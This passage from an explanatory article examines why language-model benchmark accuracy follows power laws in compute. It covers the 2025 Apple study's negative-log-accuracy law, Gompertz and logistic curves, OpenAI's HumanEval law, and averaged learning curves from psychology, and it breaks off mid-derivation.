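# Why benchmark accuracy follows power laws: question difficulty and error decay as explanations

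## Accuracy curves, power laws and two proposed explanations

A language model is a program that has learned to predict text. Researchers usually measure what a model can do with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a way of grading the answers. Accuracy, Q, is the share of items that the model answers correctly. For example, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of 0.259 for the largest model it tested on GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve an item on one try and miss it on the next. The probability that a given model solves a given item in one try is its single-attempt success rate on that item. Strictly speaking, accuracy is the average of these rates over the benchmark.

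More computing tends to raise accuracy, and researchers plot the rise in two ways. In the first plot, each point is a separate model, and the horizontal axis shows training compute, C, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. The axis is logarithmic, with equal distances representing equal factors, because compute varies so widely. The twelve compute budgets that van Adrichem and colleagues used run from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs, a factor of more than 30,000. The second plot is for a single trained model. Its horizontal axis shows k, the number of attempts at each item, and its vertical axis shows pass@k, the probability, averaged over items, that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examines such curves for models working on 128 mathematics problems. *Item Response Scaling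 Laws* (2026) calls the first relation the "pre-training downstream scaling law" and the second the "test-time scaling law".

The negative logarithm of accuracy, −log Q, often falls roughly as a power law as either compute or the number of attempts increases, though nobody designed benchmarks to produce this pattern. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, a study from Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted such formulas to twelve benchmarks. They offered no mechanism and wrote that "connecting them to item-difficulty mixtures or error-decay processes remains open".

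### Power laws and exponential decay

A power law is a relation of the form y = A/x^α, where the constant A sets the height of the curve and the exponent α sets how fast it falls. Multiplying x by a fixed factor always multiplies y by a fixed factor. In exponential decay, by contrast, adding a fixed amount to x always multiplies y by a fixed factor. For example, if a radioactive isotope has a half-life of one day, half of it is left after one day, a quarter after two and an eighth after three.

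Suppose two quantities start at 64 and halve on the first step, one following a power law with exponent 1 and the other decaying exponentially.

| x | Power law, 64/x | Exponential decay, halving with each +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 32 | 32 |
| 3 | 21.3 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.002 |

The power law halves whenever x doubles, so each halving requires twice as large an increase in x as the last. The exponential halves each time x increases by 1 and is almost zero by x = 16.

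With an exponent of 0.5, halving y takes four times as much x, and the exponents in language modelling are often smaller. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a law that Microsoft fitted to the validation loss of its own models. Validation loss measures how badly a model predicts text kept out of training. The law's exponent is 0.177, so halving the part of the loss that compute can remove takes about fifty times as much compute.

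People usually recognise a power law by plotting it on log-log axes (both scales logarithmic). Taking logarithms of y = A/x^α gives log y = log A − α log x, which is a straight line with slope −α. Exponential decay on the same axes curves downwards, ever more steeply. The test is convenient but rather weak. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, generated a million random numbers from a power law with exponent 2.5 and fitted a straight line to their histogram on log-log axes. The fit gave an exponent of 2.26, with a stated error of only 0.02. The right-hand end of the histogram was also very noisy, because few numbers fell there.

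The far end of a distribution, its tail, matters a good deal for benchmarks. The relevant tail is usually the share of extremely hard items, those with single-attempt success rates close to zero. A benchmark of ordinary size has few such items, and measuring their success rates takes a great many attempts. The slope of a straight-line fit may also change from one range of compute to another, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, not a theorem.

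### Why the formula uses −log Q

Accuracy, Q, rises with compute, C, while the power law A/C^α falls, so the power law has to describe a measure of failure. The negative logarithm of accuracy, −log Q, is suitable because it is 0 for a perfect score and grows without limit as accuracy approaches zero, just as A/C^α grows without limit as C shrinks. The error rate, 1 − Q, can never exceed 1, so a power law fitted to the error rates of good models would predict accuracies below zero for weak ones.

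When accuracy Q is close to 1, −log Q is almost equal to the error rate, 1 − Q. With natural logarithms, an accuracy of 0.99 gives a −log Q of 0.01005 and an error rate of 0.01, and an accuracy of 0.9 gives 0.105 and 0.1. For strong models, a power law in −log Q is therefore very nearly a power law in the error rate. The two measures diverge at lower accuracies: −log Q is 0.69 and the error rate 0.5 at an accuracy of 0.5, and they are 4.6 and 0.99 at an accuracy of 0.01.

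Solving −log Q = A/C^α for accuracy gives Q = exp(−A/C^α), which curves upwards at low accuracy and so has an S shape. If −log Q starts at 4 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute, accuracy rises from 2% to 14%, 37%, 61%, 78% and 88%. The gains are small at first, largest in the middle and small again towards the end. Krajewski and colleagues chose the logarithmic form partly because their curves for ARC-Easy (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of a passage) bend upwards before they flatten. Under a plain power law in accuracy itself, the gains would shrink from the start.

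On a logarithmic compute axis, this S-curve is always steepest where −log Q equals 1, an accuracy of about 37%, whatever the values of A and α. If a benchmark's accuracy, corrected for lucky guesses, rose fastest at 60%, it would not follow the law, however smooth its curve.

One averages over items before taking the logarithm. Reversing the order would give a different quantity, which would be infinite if there were even one item the model never solves. In a benchmark of a thousand items, such an item lowers the accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point.

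### Mixtures of difficulty and decaying errors

An item-difficulty mixture explains the shape of the curve as the result of averaging over many items of different difficulty. The average can be smooth and slow even when performance on each item changes abruptly or exponentially. A model might fail an item completely until its training compute passes some threshold, then solve it reliably. With repeated attempts, the chance that every attempt at one item fails falls exponentially. Radioactive fallout shows the same effect of averaging. Each isotope decays exponentially with its own half-life, but the activity of the whole mixture falls about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in time, to 10% of its one-hour level after seven hours and about 1% after forty-nine. This is a power law with an exponent of roughly 1.2. It arises because the short-lived isotopes disappear early, and slower and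 slower ones dominate what is left. Psychologists studying how people improve with practice have proved that averaged exponentials can give a power law. However, the mixture must contain slow members in the right proportions, so this kind of explanation must also explain why a benchmark should have that particular spread of difficulty.

An error-decay process could produce the curve even if all items were equally hard. The shape would come from how the chance of an error falls as compute grows, or from how errors accumulate over the steps of a task. For example, someone dialling a ten-digit telephone number from memory must get every digit right. If errors are independent and each digit has a 5% chance of being wrong, the whole number is right 60% of the time. With a 1% chance of error per digit, it is right 90% of the time, and with 0.1%, 99%. The chance of getting the whole number right,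 Q, is a product of ten probabilities. A logarithm turns that product into a sum, so −log Q is about ten times the error rate per digit. If practice made the error rate per digit fall as a power law, −log Q would follow one too. This explanation is incomplete without a reason why the error rate per step should fall in that way.

Both explanations can hold at once, because a benchmark can mix easy and hard items that each take many steps. Either process can produce the same overall curve, so plotting that curve more precisely is unlikely to distinguish them. Measurements on single items or single steps are more likely to do so.

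### Fitting, predicting and explaining

One formula can fit the data used to set its constants better than another does, yet be no better at predicting held-out models, which are left out of the fit and are usually larger. Krajewski and colleagues compared their two-constant law with a more flexible six-constant formula that allows a bend in the curve. Averaged over benchmarks, the flexible formula matched the fitting data better, with an R² of 0.993 against 0.986 (1 would be a perfect match). On the larger held-out models, the extra flexibility did not improve the forecasts. The flexible formula's mean relative error was 2.7%, against 2.0% for the two-constant law, a small difference compared with the variation between benchmarks.

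Forecasts sometimes miss by much more. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a standard S-shaped curve to the GSM8K scores of models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOPs and extended it to a model trained with 10²³. The forecast was 13 percentage points below the true score of 25.9%. Including models of up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error only to 12 points, because nearly all the smaller models scored close to zero and so showed no trend to extend. The group then let a stronger model help the weak ones by varying amounts and fitted a single curve to scores as a function of both compute and help. Using only the models up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, this curve came within 3 points of the true score. The prediction succeeded with a formula chosen because it matched the data, without a theory of how models come to solve GSM8K problems.

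Explaining an accuracy curve requires deriving its formula from assumptions about items, errors or training that can be checked separately. A good fit is not enough, since different formulas may fit equally well. Bu and colleagues describe HellaSwag accuracy with a power law in its logit, log(Q/(1 − Q)), and report a precise fit. The Apple group uses a power law in −log Q for the same benchmark. The two groups trained different models, so their results don't directly compare the formulas, but they do show that a smooth curve on one benchmark reveals little about its cause.

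A derivation can also be mathematically correct and produce the right curve, yet rest on a false assumption. Newman recounts an old argument about word frequencies, which follow a power law in ordinary English. The psychologist George Miller showed that random typing would produce one too. The number of possible words grows exponentially with their length, while the frequency of each falls exponentially, and together these give a power law with an exponent near 2, roughly the observed value. The argument requires the number of distinct words to keep growing exponentially with length. In *Moby Dick* it doesn't, at least when length is counted in letters, because there are hardly any very long words.

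Many mechanisms can produce a power law, which makes it hard to choose between explanations. In *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, Altmann (2024) separates testing a law empirically from finding a model that generates it, and remarks that models that make a law trivial often compete with models in which it reveals something important about the system. The two explanations for accuracy curves present a similar choice. If the curve comes from a mixture of question difficulties, its exponent may reflect the selection of questions as much as the models being tested, whereas a regular decay of errors with compute would make the exponent closer to a fact about learning.

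Which explanation is right matters in practice to forecasters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs already cost around $500 million in computing alone, and researchers cannot reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge. Developers would like to choose a design from small, cheap runs, and safety teams would like to know in advance at what scale a dangerous ability will appear. Both have to extrapolate, and a good fit on small models does not guarantee that the curve will hold for larger ones. Forecasts of loss face the same difficulty. The origins of its power laws are still disputed, according to *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026), with some accounts tracing them to the structure of the data and others to non-linear functions inside the model.

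With a tested explanation for the power law, a forecaster would know what to check before extending the line, instead of relying only on its having been straight so far. If the power law comes from a mixture of question difficulties, the forecaster would check how many very hard questions the benchmark contains, and removing them should make accuracy depart from the old curve. If it comes from accumulating errors, the number of steps matters more, as does whether a model can notice and correct its mistakes.

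## The 2025 Apple study: a power law in negative log accuracy

Krajewski and colleagues based their formulas on 130 training experiments. Their models range from about 40 million to 17.6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the largest were trained on about 350 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They kept nearly everything else the same. All the models are Transformers, the standard architecture for language models, and the main series used the same mix of training data, with 75% web text, 15% computer code and 10% mathematical reasoning. Accuracy figures from different developers' models would have mixed the effect of compute with differences in data and method.

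The same amount of compute can train a large model on fewer tokens or a smaller model on more. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The group kept D/N at 20 tokens per parameter to get a single curve in C. This ratio is close to the one that uses training compute best under the "Chinchilla" scaling laws of Hoffmann and colleagues (2022). Other runs used ratios up to 160, which let the group separate the effects of model size and data.

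Six of the twelve benchmarks are multiple choice: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and SciQ (science questions), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), HellaSwag, and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). WebQS and TriviaQA contain factual questions, and GSM8K contains mathematics problems. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. HumanEval and LBPP consist of programming tasks. Krajewski and colleagues remark that a benchmark's accuracy aggregates many individual trends, so its curve depends heavily on which items the benchmark contains. They therefore looked empirically for one formula that would fit all twelve.

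### Correcting for lucky guesses

A model that knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right, whereas the formula exp(−A/C^α) starts from zero. For multiple-choice benchmarks the group therefore rescaled accuracy before fitting:

Q′ = (Q − g)/(1 − g)

Here g is the accuracy of pure guessing. The formula follows from assuming that a model knows the answers to a share K of the items and guesses the rest. Its accuracy is then K + (1 − K)g, and solving for K gives Q′. With g = 0.25, an accuracy of 0.80 becomes 0.73. Real models also have partial knowledge, such as being able to rule out two of four options, and the correction counts this as knowing some fraction of the answer.

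The rescaling is linear, so if g is the same for every item, correcting each item and then averaging gives the same result as correcting the average. The correction therefore does not itself create or hide a mixture of difficulties. However, it can distort the low end of a curve if the assumed guessing rate is slightly wrong. If the true rate is 0.25 and someone uses 0.27, −log Q′ changes from 0.31 to 0.32 at an accuracy of 0.80, but from 2.7 to 3.2 at an accuracy of 0.30.

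For five of the benchmarks, Krajewski and colleagues measured g instead of assuming it. They trained ten very small models, each with less than 10¹⁷ FLOPs, and averaged their scores. The averages were 29% on ARC-Easy and 21.5% on ARC-Challenge, although random guessing would give about 25% on both, since most of their questions have four options. Even a nearly untrained model assigns some answers higher probability than others, which can raise or lower its score.

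The group also excluded from the fit every run that scored within five percentage points of chance (two points for LBPP, which was hard for all their models), because these low scores were especially noisy. On a four-option benchmark, the fit therefore uses only corrected accuracies above about 7%. The cut-off introduces a small bias because, near the boundary, it keeps runs with lucky scores and drops those with unlucky ones. This raises the low end of the curve and makes the fitted exponent slightly too small.

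### The compute law and its constants

With Q now standing for corrected accuracy where guessing matters, the law for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters is

−log Q = A/C^α

Taking logarithms again gives log(−log Q) = log A − α log C, a straight line that ordinary least squares can fit. Each benchmark has its own A and α. Krajewski and colleagues call this a "two-parameter scaling law" in the abstract of the version presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

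The published table of constants appears to have the wrong column headings. For ARC-Easy it lists A as 0.832 and α as 8.5, which would give every model in the study a perfect score. The numbers reproduce the measured accuracies if the columns instead contain e^(−α) and log A. On that reading, the exponents range from 0.13 for WebQS to 0.37 for GSM8K. The following figures come from the same constants.

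| Benchmark | α | Increase in compute that halves −log Q | Compute at which the curve is steepest (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.27 | 14 times | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| ARC-Easy | 0.18 | 43 times | 1.1 × 10²⁰ |
| HellaSwag | 0.29 | 11 times | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |
| GSM8K | 0.37 | 6 times | 5 × 10²¹ |
| HumanEval | 0.18 | 52 times | 1.6 × 10²² |
| WebQS | 0.13 | 210 times | 3 × 10²³ |
| LBPP | 0.14 | 150 times | 6 × 10²⁴ |

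The last column matters because the law predicts that every curve is steepest at a corrected accuracy of 37%. The compute law is based on runs that used between about 3 × 10¹⁸ and 4 × 10²² FLOPs. On SciQ, even the smallest of these models should be past the steepest point, and on WebQS and LBPP the largest have not reached it. The data for these three benchmarks cover only one side of the steepest point, so we cannot use them to check whether it falls where the law predicts. ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and GSM8K are better tests.

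The form of the law does not seem specific to one mixture of training data. The group trained a second series of models on C4, a collection of web pages, with 44 compute budgets between 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs. These models stayed at chance on code and mathematics, for which C4 provides little training. On eight other benchmarks, their accuracy rose more than ten points above chance, and the law again fitted well.

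Krajewski and colleagues also applied the formula to the average score on ten benchmarks, which it should not describe exactly. An average of curves of the form exp(−A/C^α) with different constants is not another curve of that form, and they acknowledge that the theoretically correct formula for the average is unclear. Even so, the fit predicted the average scores of larger models with a mean error of 1.2 percentage points. A similarly good fit on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the formula is exact there, and a theory of accuracy curves may only need to reproduce the law approximately.

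### Separate terms for parameters and tokens

For models with different ratios of tokens to parameters, Krajewski and colleagues replaced compute with two terms:

−log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β

They adapted this from Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss, which has a third, constant term for the irreducible loss. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would be unsure of the next word. A benchmark question normally has a right answer, and the group assumed that a model with unlimited compute would always find it. Accuracy would then approach 1 and −log Q would approach 0, so neither law needs a constant. The assumption fails where an answer key contains mistakes, and in an appendix the group tried adding a ceiling on accuracy.

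The fitted constants can be used to divide a model's shortfall between size and data. For a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 137 billion tokens, the ARC-Easy constants give 0.31 for the parameter term and 0.17 for the token term. The total of 0.48 corresponds to a corrected accuracy of 62%, or 73% before correction. Doubling the tokens at the same model size would raise the uncorrected accuracy to about 75%.

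Adding terms in −log Q is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the law can also be written as Q = exp(−A/N^α) × exp(−B/D^β). Mathematically, it is as if a model had to pass two independent tests on each item, one limited by its size and the other by its training data. Krajewski and colleagues do not propose this interpretation, though it resembles an error-decay process, in which success requires several things to go right. They took the additive form from research on loss rather than from observing two such tests.

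The two laws are not fully compatible. At 20 tokens per parameter, N and D both grow as the square root of C, so the two-term law becomes a sum of two powers of compute, with exponents α/2 and β/2. This sum is a single power law only if α and β are equal. For ARC-Easy they nearly are, at 0.375 and 0.381, and half of either is close to the compute law's exponent of 0.18. For LBPP they are 0.71 and 0.16, so the sum falls quickly until the parameter term has mostly disappeared and slowly after that, while the compute law has the same exponent throughout.

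The group tested the two-term law by holding out every run above 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and every run at the highest ratio, 160 tokens per parameter. The average error was 1.8 percentage points (6.4% in relative terms) on the held-out runs and 0.9 points (4.1%) on the runs used for fitting. Another law, for pass@k, adds the number of attempts as a variable.

### Forecasting larger models

As the main test of the compute law, Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to training runs of between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, then used it to predict the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The predictions were off by an average of only 2.0 percentage points, although others had called such forecasts unreliable.

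They compared it with the more flexible six-constant formula, a broken power law that Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2023 for curves whose slope changes:

Q = a + b C^(−c₀) (1 + (C/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The part after a behaves as a power law with exponent c₀ well below the compute level d and c₀ + c₁ well above it, and f controls how gradual the change is. On the held-out models, each formula was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks.

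| Benchmark | Average error of the compute law (percentage points) | Average error of the broken power law (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| SciQ | 0.5 | 0.5 (slightly lower) |
| PIQA | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| HellaSwag | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| Winogrande | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| WebQS | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| TriviaQA | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| LAMBADA | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| GSM8K | 5.6 | 8.1 |
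| HumanEval | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| LBPP | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| All twelve | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The simpler formula has a lower average error only because of ARC-Easy and GSM8K. Without those two benchmarks, both formulas have an average error of 1.7 points. This is a good result for a formula with a third as many constants, but it doesn't show that accuracy follows that formula.

The constants of the broken power law are hard to interpret as facts about learning. When the group fitted it to all their runs, the break d was at more compute than the largest model used on every benchmark, so it does not mark a change of slope that they observed. The extra constants just make the curve more flexible. For GSM8K, the fitted accuracy approaches 152% as compute grows without limit.

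On HellaSwag, the average error of three points is considerable compared with the gain that the law was meant to predict, since the constants from all the runs imply a rise of about nine points over the whole held-out range. That range is also short, covering less than one power of ten, while the fitting range covers more than three. However, the group varied the cut-off between fitted and held-out runs and found that the compute law's errors stayed fairly low on most benchmarks.

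The study reports average relative errors of 2.0% and 2.7% for the two formulas, but its results for individual benchmarks average 4.7% and 5.0%. The authors describe both pairs of figures as averages over all the benchmarks, but the lower pair matches the averages for just five: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. These are the multiple-choice benchmarks that the authors scored with an adjustment for answer length. The other seven include GSM8K, where the compute law's relative error was 9.7%, and LBPP, where it was 13.4%.

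The lower averages come from a comparison with two-stage forecasts, which first fit loss as a function of compute, then accuracy as a function of loss. *Item Response Scaling Laws* calls this the traditional approach. Krajewski and colleagues used the negative log-probability that a model gives to the correct answer as the loss, and tried both a straight line and a logistic curve to map loss to accuracy. The relative errors averaged 6.7% with the line and 6.4% with the logistic curve, about three times that of the direct law. They attribute the larger errors to compounding, since a small error in the forecast loss becomes a larger one in accuracy. They add that the two-stage methods often fit the training data better, but in their own averages both two-stage methods fit it worse than either direct formula.

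This result concerns forecasting and does not show that accuracy is unrelated to loss. Within the range of the data, logistic curves based on various measures of loss tracked accuracy closely, with R² above 0.95. In an error-decay explanation, a model's accuracy could still depend on how well it predicts text, even if the two-stage route extrapolates poorly.

### Gompertz and logistic curves

In terms of log compute, the Apple law is a well-known growth curve. If x = log C, then C^(−α) = e^(−αx), and the law becomes

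Q = exp(−e^(−α(x − x₀))), where x₀ = (log A)/α

This is a Gompertz curve, named after the actuary Benjamin Gompertz, who studied human mortality in the 1820s. *Incremental Learning with Accuracy Prediction of Social and Individual Properties* (2011) mentions mobile-phone uptake and tumour growth among the curve's uses, and applies it to the accuracy of predictions about phone users as data accumulate. The horizontal axis in that work is time, so the negative logarithm of accuracy, measured relative to its ceiling, decays exponentially with time. If the horizontal axis is log compute instead, the same quantity falls as a power law of compute.

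Many researchers fit a logistic curve instead:

Q = 1/(1 + (C₀/C)^β)

On a logistic curve, the logit, log(Q/(1 − Q)), rises linearly with log compute. The curve is symmetrical and steepest at 50% accuracy. The Gompertz curve is steepest at 37% and leaves 0% more abruptly than it approaches 100%.

To compare the two curves, suppose both pass through 50% at compute C₀ with the same slope, and the Gompertz curve has α = 0.3. The Gompertz slope at C₀, per unit of natural log compute, is αQ(−log Q) = 0.104. The logistic slope there is β/4, so β = 0.416.

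| Compute | Gompertz accuracy | Logistic accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| C₀/10,000 | 0.00002 | 0.02 |
| C₀/100 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| C₀/10 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| C₀ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 C₀ | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 100 C₀ | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 10,000 C₀ | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Between C₀/10 and 10 C₀, a hundredfold range of compute, the curves never differ by more than three percentage points, about the size of an ordinary forecasting error in the Apple study. At high compute, the error rate falls as a power law under both curves, with an exponent of 0.3 for the Gompertz and 0.416 for the logistic. The curves differ most clearly at low compute, where each tenfold cut in compute reduces logistic accuracy by a roughly constant factor but Gompertz accuracy by a growing one. At C₀/100, the logistic curve predicts twice the accuracy of the Gompertz. On a four-option benchmark, a model with a corrected accuracy of 0.06 is also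 within five points of chance, so the Apple group would have excluded it. Their filter removes noisy scores, but also the runs that would best distinguish the two curves.

They did not fit a logistic curve directly to log compute, and the studies that prefer one leave the question open. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) studied reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training reinforces its successful attempts. The paper fitted a logistic curve with an adjustable ceiling to the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems. It found this fit much more stable than a power law, but did not compare it with a Gompertz curve. It too left out the earliest, low-compute part of training.

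*EdgeBench* (2026) followed five models through twelve hours of learning in test environments and averaged their scores over 134 tasks. A logistic curve fitted these averages better than several other S-shaped curves, including a Gompertz curve in log time. This is some evidence against the Gompertz form, although the horizontal axis is the time an agent spends learning, not the compute used to train it. The fit also improved as the average included more tasks. One would expect this if the smooth curve described the average and not each task, but it could also happen because averaging reduces noise.

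In November 2026 Bu and colleagues, at Meta, fitted HellaSwag accuracy with both a logistic curve in log compute, which had an adjustable ceiling, and their power law for the logit. They allowed for guessing by writing the logit as log((Q − a)/(1 − Q)), where Q is uncorrected accuracy and a is the score from guessing. This equals the logit of the corrected accuracy, since the factor 1 − a cancels. The two formulas are different laws, although Bu and colleagues describe them as similar and the curves may well look alike over the range of their models. On a logistic curve without a ceiling below 1, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the logit, whereas under the power law the amount added grows or shrinks by a fixed factor each time. If it shrinks, accuracy levels off below 1. If it grows, the error rate eventually falls faster than any power of compute.

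The three formulas for HellaSwag differ mainly outside the range where good data exist. A mixture of question difficulties or an error-decay process would therefore still be a serious candidate explanation even if it implied a logistic curve instead of the Apple law.

### GPT-4's earlier law for HumanEval

OpenAI had already used a similar law in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. According to Krajewski and colleagues, it fitted a power law to the mean log pass rate of smaller models on HumanEval and extrapolated across a thousandfold difference in compute. The pass rate is how often a model solves a given programming task in a single attempt. OpenAI extrapolated much further than Apple, which covered a factor of 6.7, but on only one benchmark.

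OpenAI took the logarithm of each item's pass rate and then averaged, while Apple averaged first and then took the logarithm. For two items with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1, the average of −log p is 1.20, while −log of the average is 0.69. The two results are equal only when every item has the same pass rate.

Mixing items therefore affects the two laws differently. Suppose each item follows its own law, −log p = a/C^α, with the same exponent for all items and a larger a for harder ones. The average of −log p is then (average of a)/C^α, a power law with the same exponent however widely the difficulties vary. The negative logarithm of the average p generally does not follow such a power law. The next table shows an easy and a hard item, with α = 0.3 for both.

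| Compute | Success rate, easy item | Success rate, hard item | Average of −log p | −log of average p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C₀ | 0.61 | 0.02 | 2.25 | 1.16 |
| 100 C₀ | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 C₀ | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The average of −log p falls by a factor of 4.0 at each step, as expected for an exponent of 0.3. The last column falls by factors of 2.5 and then 3.5, which correspond to exponents of 0.20 and 0.27. At C₀ nearly all the accuracy comes from the easy item, and the hard item contributes little until later steps. In this example, mixing easy and hard items gives the benchmark a smaller exponent than its items have and curves its line on a log-log plot.

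OpenAI's measure can therefore give a straight line with any spread of difficulty, provided that the items share an exponent. If their exponents differ, the items that improve most slowly dominate at high compute, and this line bends too. Apple's measure gives a straight line only if the items are much alike or their difficulties happen to be spread in a way that preserves the power law. Calculating both measures from the same item-by-item results would show how much the mix of items contributes to the shape of the curve.

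A drawback of OpenAI's measure is that it gives great weight to very hard items. If one item's success rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the benchmark's accuracy hardly changes, but that item's −log p rises by 2.3. A single unsolved item would make the average infinite, so the law can cover only items that every model in the fit solves at least occasionally.

According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI found individual items on which performance sometimes fell as compute increased, even though the aggregate trend was smooth. Those items cannot be following a power law, so the smoothness of the aggregate must come at least partly from averaging. The Apple group suggests sorting the items in its own benchmarks by underlying difficulty to find out when to expect a predictable curve.

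## Averaged practice curves in psychology

Psychologists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether a smooth average curve describes the people behind it. The best-known case is the power law of practice, according to which the time someone takes over a task falls as a power of the number of times they have done it:

T = B/N^α

Here T is the time taken on trial N, and B is the time taken on the first trial. Snoddy published an early example in 1926, for people tracing mazes they could see only in a mirror. Newell and Rosenbloom (1981), in *Cognitive Skills and Their Acquisition*, collected many more and argued that the law holds for every kind of learning by practice, including skills that don't depend on hand and eye. They mostly measured speed, with the quality of performance roughly constant, but the law seemed to hold for other measures too.

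*Learning by Chunking* (Rosenbloom and Newell, 1982) explains practice curves by the way people learn chunks, which are patterns they have come to treat as one unit. An experienced telegraph operator, for example, hears whole words instead of letters. The explanation assumes that people process a chunk faster than its separate parts and that they acquire new chunks at a constant average rate. Chunks learned early help on almost every trial because small patterns recur often, but larger patterns recur less often, so each new chunk saves less time than the ones before it.

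They applied the theory to Seibel's task, in which ten lights stand above ten buttons and a person presses the button below each lit light. A given pair of lights has only four possible states, and each comes up about once in four trials. The full row has 1,023 combinations (excluding the one with every light off), so each comes up about once in 1,023 trials. Seibel's practice data cover 76,725 trials, 75 for each combination, and roughly follow a power law.

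Rosenbloom and Newell's full computer model took so much computation that they ran it on only nine trials with five lights. For long runs they used a simpler simulation that estimated the time per trial from the number of patterns needed. Over 72,633 trials, the simulated practice curve was close to a straight line on log-log axes. However, a simulated learner that formed a chunk at every opportunity would have mastered the whole task within four passes through the combinations, so they set the chance of forming a chunk to 1 in 100. The simulation shows that chunking can produce a power law in a single learner, given a suitable learning rate, but not that people's curves arise this way.

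### Exponential learners and averaged data

Another explanation is that each person improves exponentially, and the power law appears only when researchers average people together. Anderson and Tweney examined this possibility in 1997, using forgetting curves. In one of their examples, two memory scores decay exponentially, one slowly and the other very fast.

| Time | Slow decay | Fast decay | Average |
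|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 75 | 85 |
| 2 | 90.25 | 3.75 | 47 |
| 3 | 85.7 | 0.2 | 43 |

The average drops steeply while the fast curve is falling, then levels off because almost all that remains comes from the slow curve. A power law fits the average better than an exponential does, with an R² of 0.93 against 0.84, although neither curve is a power law.

Averaging the logarithms of the scores avoids this distortion, because the logarithm of an exponential curve is a straight line and an average of straight lines is straight. Anderson and Tweney averaged the results of several published memory experiments both ways. For Keppel and Underwood's experiment, a power law fit the ordinary average better (an R² of 0.99, against 0.92 for an exponential), while an exponential fit the average of the logarithms slightly better (0.99, against 0.97 for a power law). Apple's and OpenAI's measures of benchmark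 accuracy differ in the same way.

Averaging exponential curves doesn't always produce a power law. Anderson and Tweney simulated experiments with twenty people who each forgot exponentially, at rates that varied moderately around 0.2. A power law fitted the average curve better than an exponential in only 5% of the experiments, because the rates were too similar. That share rose when they added random noise to each score. Memory scores cannot be negative, so the simulation removed any value below zero. Near zero, the remaining noise mostly pushed scores upwards, which gave the average curve a long, flat tail. At the highest noise level, the power law fitted better in 97% of the experiments. The lower limit of a scale can therefore produce a spurious power law even when people forget at similar rates.

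*The Power Law Repealed* (Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort, 2000) tested the power law of practice on individual learners, using 40 data sets from 24 experiments with 475 people. According to *On the time course of short-term forgetting*, an exponential fit better than a power law in more than 80% of individual cases, and averaging biased the results towards a power law. The later paper, which studied the sense of balance, found a similar effect in its own measurements. Fitted to each person separately, a power law had an average error 31% larger than an exponential's, but the difference was negligible when a single curve was fitted to all 921 measurements.

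Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort, with Nathan Evans, revised the exponential law in *Refining the Law of Practice* (2018). They allowed for an initial delay, so that learning could start slowly, speed up and then slow down again, and they used a statistical method that pools people's data while limiting the distortion from averaging. A delayed exponential outperformed the other models in a clear majority of the types of task they examined.

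Other evidence is less favourable to exponentials. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) analysed 25,280 individual curves from four cognitive tasks, each with 500 measurements. Several power laws joined end to end described these curves significantly better than one power law, even after a correction for the extra constants. At the joins, performance usually dipped briefly and then rose above its earlier level, perhaps because people had changed strategy. Averaging would smooth out these changes, since they happen at different times for different people. The individual curves are clearly not all simple exponentials, but a single power law does not describe them well either.

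### Deriving a power law from exponentials

Anderson and Tweney found no general formula for the average of many exponential curves. *Power Laws from Individual Differences in Learning and Forgetting* (Murre and Chessa, 2011) shows that an exact one exists for a common distribution of learning rates. It uses the probability of an error instead of the time per trial. Suppose that a learner with rate λ has an error probability of exp(−λt) after practising for a time t. Every learner then starts by getting everything wrong, and errors disappear faster when λ is larger.

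Now let the rates follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of distributions over positive numbers, with shape a and scale s. Its density is

f(λ) = λ^(a−1) e^(−λ/s) / (Γ(a) s^a)

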